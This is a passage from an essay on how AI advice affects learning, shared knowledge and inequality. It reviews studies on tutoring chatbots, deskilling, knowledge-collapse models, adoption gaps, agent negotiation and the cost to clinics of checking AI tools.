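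During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, though they did not think they had learned less. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI. Hints therefore largely prevented the harm, but the tutor group showed no clear gain in knowledge despite its much higher practice scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers, because the ordinary chatbot got the problems right only about half the time. Today's models would rarely fail at school maths, and a chatbot that is always right might teach more, or might tempt pupils to copy even more often.

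*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, found a similar pattern in adults. In the study, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group had not finished significantly faster. Within the AI group, those who handed over the work scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or questioned the code after the AI had written it, scored 65% or more. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so part of this gap may reflect who was keener to learn.

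Even brief use can have an effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people, in which participants did better on maths and reading tasks while they had AI help. When the help was removed after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up sooner than people who had worked alone. Doctors' performance without AI also fell at four Polish clinics, according to a 2025 study in a *Lancet* journal. They found growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

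These experiments support Koralus's preference for tutors over oracles, but they measured maths, code and medical skill, while he wanted questions that lead people to stable views. Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia (2026), in *Guided Sensemaking*, have designed a tool that questions people as they write arguments, but they have not yet tested whether it improves their reasoning.

### When good advice erodes shared knowledge

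In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that when a person loses a skill but keeps an excellent advisor, everyone else may be worse off, even if that person doesn't mind. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Someone who works hard on a case learns about both, and a little of the general knowledge reaches everyone else. Nobody is paid for sharing it, so people consider only their own case when deciding how hard to work. When AI advises them on the particular case, they work less, and less general knowledge reaches others.

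General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and new treatments appear. If X is the precision of what a community knows and E is what its members' work adds in a period, the next period's precision is

new X = 1 / (1/(X + E) + Σ²)

where Σ² measures how fast the world changes. Take Σ² = 0.25 and E = 2 (invented figures, like the rest of this example). X then settles at 2, which in the model gives people an 84% chance of getting the general part right. If they also have an 84% chance with the particular case, they get both right 71% of the time. Now an AI raises the chance with the particular case to 99%, and success jumps to 83%. But suppose people respond by doing a quarter of the work. X slowly falls to about 1.2, the chance with the general part falls to 72%, and success drifts back to 71%. People have at least saved themselves some effort. But thinner general knowledge makes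 effort less rewarding, so they cut back again. If they halve their work once more, success settles at 64%, below where it started, even though the AI is as accurate as ever.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, AI lowers the stock of general knowledge but can't destroy it. Above 4%, a community whose knowledge falls below a critical level keeps losing it, and a sufficiently accurate AI reduces every community's knowledge to zero. At 4%, a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third, which is a very strong response. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and that professional standards and curiosity keep many people working even when the reward falls. Doctors, for instance,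 have to complete their training however good their software is.

They also cite the most direct evidence for the mechanism. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Some of that reasoning may have moved to private chats and company pages, where nobody else can learn from it.

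The model's weakest assumption in 2026 is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AI systems now prove new theorems, and people can study the proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI produces some new knowledge, the stock of general knowledge doesn't fall to zero, but it can still shrink. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model replaces each generation with the next all at once, leaving out the older people who teach the young.

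Two remedies follow from the model. One is to limit the accuracy of AI advice. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a temporary ban on AI that gives personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and it would be hard to justify to a patient who got worse advice as a result. The other remedy is to pool more widely what people learn, which always helps in the model. This is a strong argument for public forums, open records and Community Notes. It does not support having many AI companies, because ten accurate advisors would discourage effort just as one does.

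### Effort that people don't want to make

Almost every tool that improved judgment in these studies asked people to do something, such as rate notes, vote on statements or work from a hint. Designers can require this effort, but people dislike being made to do it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people make decisions about food with an AI's help. Before seeing its suggestion, some had to make their own decision, others had to wait, and others had to click to request it. These requirements made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most with this. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited the most.

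The tools have helped most where people could find out who was right, as in forecasting and school maths, or where no faction cared, as with scams. Writing and rating 51 accurate notes on a disputed election took volunteers a good deal of time, but the notes corrected nothing in public. A large share of the corrections that volunteers write for X go unseen because too few other volunteers rate them.

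## Who gets good advice and who does not

Rating notes, comparing sources and working from hints take time and some schooling, which people have in very unequal amounts. A society that relies on tools that require this work could end up with well-checked advice for people who can check it and much worse advice for everyone else. The fairness argument for a central service is that the state, or a body it funds, would offer everyone the same excellent advisor for free, as it does with public libraries and public broadcasting. A professor and a cleaner who listen to the same public radio station hear the same news, and if the quality drops, the professor's complaints can help both.

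Radio costs the same to broadcast however many people listen, but each AI answer adds to the computing bill. Suppose an answer costs one cent (an invented figure) and 50 million people each ask ten questions a day. The service would cost about $1.8 billion a year, or $36.50 a person. The BBC's licence fee raises roughly twice that per head in Britain, so a rich country could afford it.

The argument against a free public advisor is that its errors do the most harm to people who have no other source. Suppose it gets one medical question in 20 wrong, and a family doctor misses one in five of those errors. A patient with a family doctor would then act on a wrong answer 1% of the time, compared with 5% for a patient without one. This difference is also a reason to make the advisor as good as possible. Cutting its error rate from 5% to 2% would prevent three mistakes per hundred questions for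 the patient without a doctor, and fewer than one for the patient with a doctor.

The library comparison is also a better argument for several tools than for a single advisor, because a library lends books that contradict one another. A government could pay for everyone to use any of several advisors, which would be equally fair and wouldn't leave the poorest people with a single source.

### Who uses AI

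Microsoft estimates that 28.8% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap between individual countries can be much wider. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% for Thailand.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the gap in AI use between North and South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the first quarter of 2026. The ratio barely changed, with people in the North 1.75 times as likely to use AI in the earlier period and 1.78 times as likely in the later one. Part of the gap comes from internet access, which Microsoft puts at 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South. Among people online, roughly 31% in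 the North and 23% in the South used AI in the first quarter. Most working-age people live in the South, so about two thirds of AI users do too, and any weakness in free chatbots mainly affects them.

These figures are rough. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use from anonymous data that Microsoft's products send back, adjusted for people who use other devices. This method gave 31.3% for the United States in early 2026, when 49% of adults told Pew that they use chatbots. The two sources define a user differently, which may explain much of the gap. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the levels, and Misra and colleagues found that use rises strongly with GDP.

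Inside the United States, the gaps follow income and education. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) tracked personal use of AI by education during 2025:

| Education | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 39% | 51% | 50% |
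| Some college | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 59% | 68% | 78% |

AI use among the least educated group stopped growing after August, while graduates kept adopting it. Each poll had about 1,100 people, so a change of a few points could be chance, but a gap of 28 points is too large to be chance.

A free public advisor might not close these gaps, because the best-known chatbots already have free versions. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, six in ten told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. Pew didn't ask about cost. Data privacy was the second most common major reason, so a public service with strict privacy rules might attract some of the people who worry about their data.

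### What free users get

Companies usually keep their strongest models, or heavy use of them, for customers who pay. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send a limited number of messages before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version, GPT-5 mini. Subscribers got higher limits, and those on the $200-a-month plan also got a more powerful version. Free users also see ads. An ordinary $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.4% of a $60,000 income and 24% of a $1,000 one.

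It is hard to say how much worse the free answers are, because companies publish test scores for each model but a free user may get answers from two or three models in one afternoon. There may be no difference on questions that even a small model answers correctly, such as the usual side effects of a vaccine.

A user's language once made a large difference to the quality of AI answers and now makes a smaller one, at least for widely spoken languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023, according to Microsoft's report. GPT-4o scored 89% and 80% in 2024, which still meant nearly twice as many wrong answers in Japanese as in English. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%).

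AI models seem to attract more users when their language skills improve. AI use in South Korea rose from 30.7% to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after a surge that Microsoft links to GPT-5's much better Korean. However, Microsoft sells AI, and other changes in Korea in those months may also have contributed.

Japanese and Korean speakers are numerous and well-off, and have plenty of written text in their languages. The multilingual test that Microsoft relies on covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but a good average can include a poor score in one of them. The test also leaves out thousands of languages, such as Krio, which most people in Sierra Leone speak.

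### Who gains from the same tool

Equal access to a tool doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 Sierra Leonean schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the 48 maths classes to use Gemini's tutoring mode in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pairs of pupils shared a device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. An outside company wrote and scored the tests.

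Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.5 standard deviations. The trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of tablets and a new kind of lesson.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting level, so a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 and a pupil one below gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker pupils back, and say that more capable AI won't fix this without changes to the lessons.

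Results from other trials are mixed. When Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers who got AI suggestions during chats, the least experienced gained the most. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave several hundred Kenyan business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp, those with stronger businesses improved and those with weaker ones did worse than without it. This may be because the support workers needed a good reply to a familiar problem, which they could copy, while the business owners had to judge which suggestions suited their business and carry them out. If so, a central advisor will reduce inequality on questions like the vaccine's side effects, and may increase it on questions like how to run a business.

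### Better agents, better prices

Some advice is valuable only if it is better than the other side's. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of its employees, who let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents first interviewed the employees, then wrote the listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back.

The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and nobody knew this. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price on either side of a sale. An Opus agent sold one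 broken bicycle for $65, while in another run a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The people who got worse deals didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated both kinds of agent's deals at about 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

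This was a small pilot among colleagues who traded cheap things, and all the agents came from one company. A difference of an eighth would matter a great deal in a lease or a wage. A single public advisor would remove the advantage if both sides used it, but a landlord could still pay for a better one, as he can now hire a lawyer against a tenant who has legal aid.

### What checking costs a clinic

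Having many AI tools instead of one central oracle also makes more work for institutions, because each one has to choose its tools, check them and keep them up to date. Most of this work doesn't shrink with the size of the institution. To be fairly sure of catching a fault that affects one answer in 100, a village clinic has to ask about 300 questions, the same as a national ministry.

Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes to judge each answer, so that checking 300 answers takes 50 hours. If the provider updates its model four times a year, checking every update takes the clinic 200 hours a year. A clinic with two nurses has about 3,600 working hours a year, while a ministry with 5,000 staff has about 9 million.

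| | Village clinic | National ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one advisor | 5.6% of all working time | 0.002% |
| Checking three advisors | 16.7% | 0.007% |

The clinic would spend one hour in 18 checking a single advisor, or one in six comparing three. Clinics will instead pick a well-known product without checking it, so leaving each institution to choose for itself may produce a monoculture among the small ones.

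Each clinic has much less checking to do if clinics share the work. If 200 clinics split one set of checks, each contributes an hour a year, but a fault that the testers overlook reaches all 200. With four separate teams, each clinic contributes four hours. If each team misses a given fault one time in five, and their errors are independent, all four will miss it one time in 625. Teams that trained at the same medical school would do worse, because they would tend to miss the same faults. Each clinic would also still have to check whether the advisor has the right information about which medicines the clinic stocks.

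### Open models, public models and shared checks

Open-weight models need less repeated checking. A model on the clinic's own computer doesn't change until somebody replaces it, so the clinic has to spend the 50 hours only once per model. But the model's answers won't reflect a safety warning published next spring unless the clinic supplies it, and somebody has to maintain the computer. So far, the people who have gained most from these models are those with engineers, such as the company that retrained DeepSeek-R1 to discuss subjects censored in China.

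Publicly funded models could spare small institutions some of that work. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They published the model's parameters and documented the training data and methods, so outsiders can check for the state-written text that influenced other models. Apertus shows that a small country can build an open, multilingual model. Its makers offered it for others to build chatbots and translation tools on, so it doesn't show whether a public advisor would reach the people whom commercial ones miss.

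The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI" for poorer countries, meaning affordable tools that each do one task and suit local languages and needs. It also recommends that governments improve electricity, internet connections and skills. A tool that only helps nurses with dosages is easier to check than a chatbot that will discuss anything.

Medicine already has a shared checking service that works. Since 2001 the World Health Organization has assessed medicines and inspected the factories that make them, and United Nations agencies and countries without strong regulators use its list to decide what to buy. Nothing comparable seems to exist yet for AI advisors. Such a service would be harder to run because a commercial chatbot, unlike a tablet, may change after it is inspected.

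### Reasoners and receivers

Wright (2025) argues in *Cognitive Castes* that better access won't help, though all these remedies assume it will. On his account, a minority with training in logic and a habit of testing claims uses AI to reason better, while the majority treats it as an oracle and stops thinking. He blames interfaces that reward quick, passive use and proposes education in reasoning as the remedy.

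The paper's formal proof assumes most of what it needs to show, since one of its premises is that AI users without critical knowledge can't judge what is true. It also concludes only that some users are in this position. The claim about the majority rests on a rough estimate of how many people reason poorly.

The trials and surveys support half of the claim. In Sierra Leone, the pupils who started ahead gained most, and American graduates are increasing their lead over people who left education after high school. But many of those who left after high school don't use AI at all, and Wright's division into two castes doesn't account for them.

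There is less evidence that most people passively accept AI's answers. beSpacific's *How many Americans are using AI and how?* describes a June 2025 US Census Bureau survey, which found that 35% of households used AI to find information but only 14% of people trusted what it told them. Most respondents don't seem to treat AI as an oracle, though they may still act on answers they say they distrust.

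Wright also says that skill in writing prompts matters more than access. In Project Deal, the opposite was true, at least for bargaining. Telling an agent to negotiate hard made no significant difference to prices once the researchers accounted for the owners' higher asking prices, but the choice of model did.

The Sierra Leonean pupils are the hardest for him to explain. They had few of the advantages he considers necessary, yet only 5% of their conversations with Gemini were mainly attempts to get an answer, and 91% were attempts to understand something or practise a skill. Gemini's tutoring mode encouraged this by mostly asking questions, and the teachers had planned the lessons around it. Google and Fab AI had expected few pupils to use the tool much, because voluntary take-up of new educational technology is often about 5%. With a teacher in charge, 69% of the pupils used it for at least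 the 12 hours the researchers asked for.
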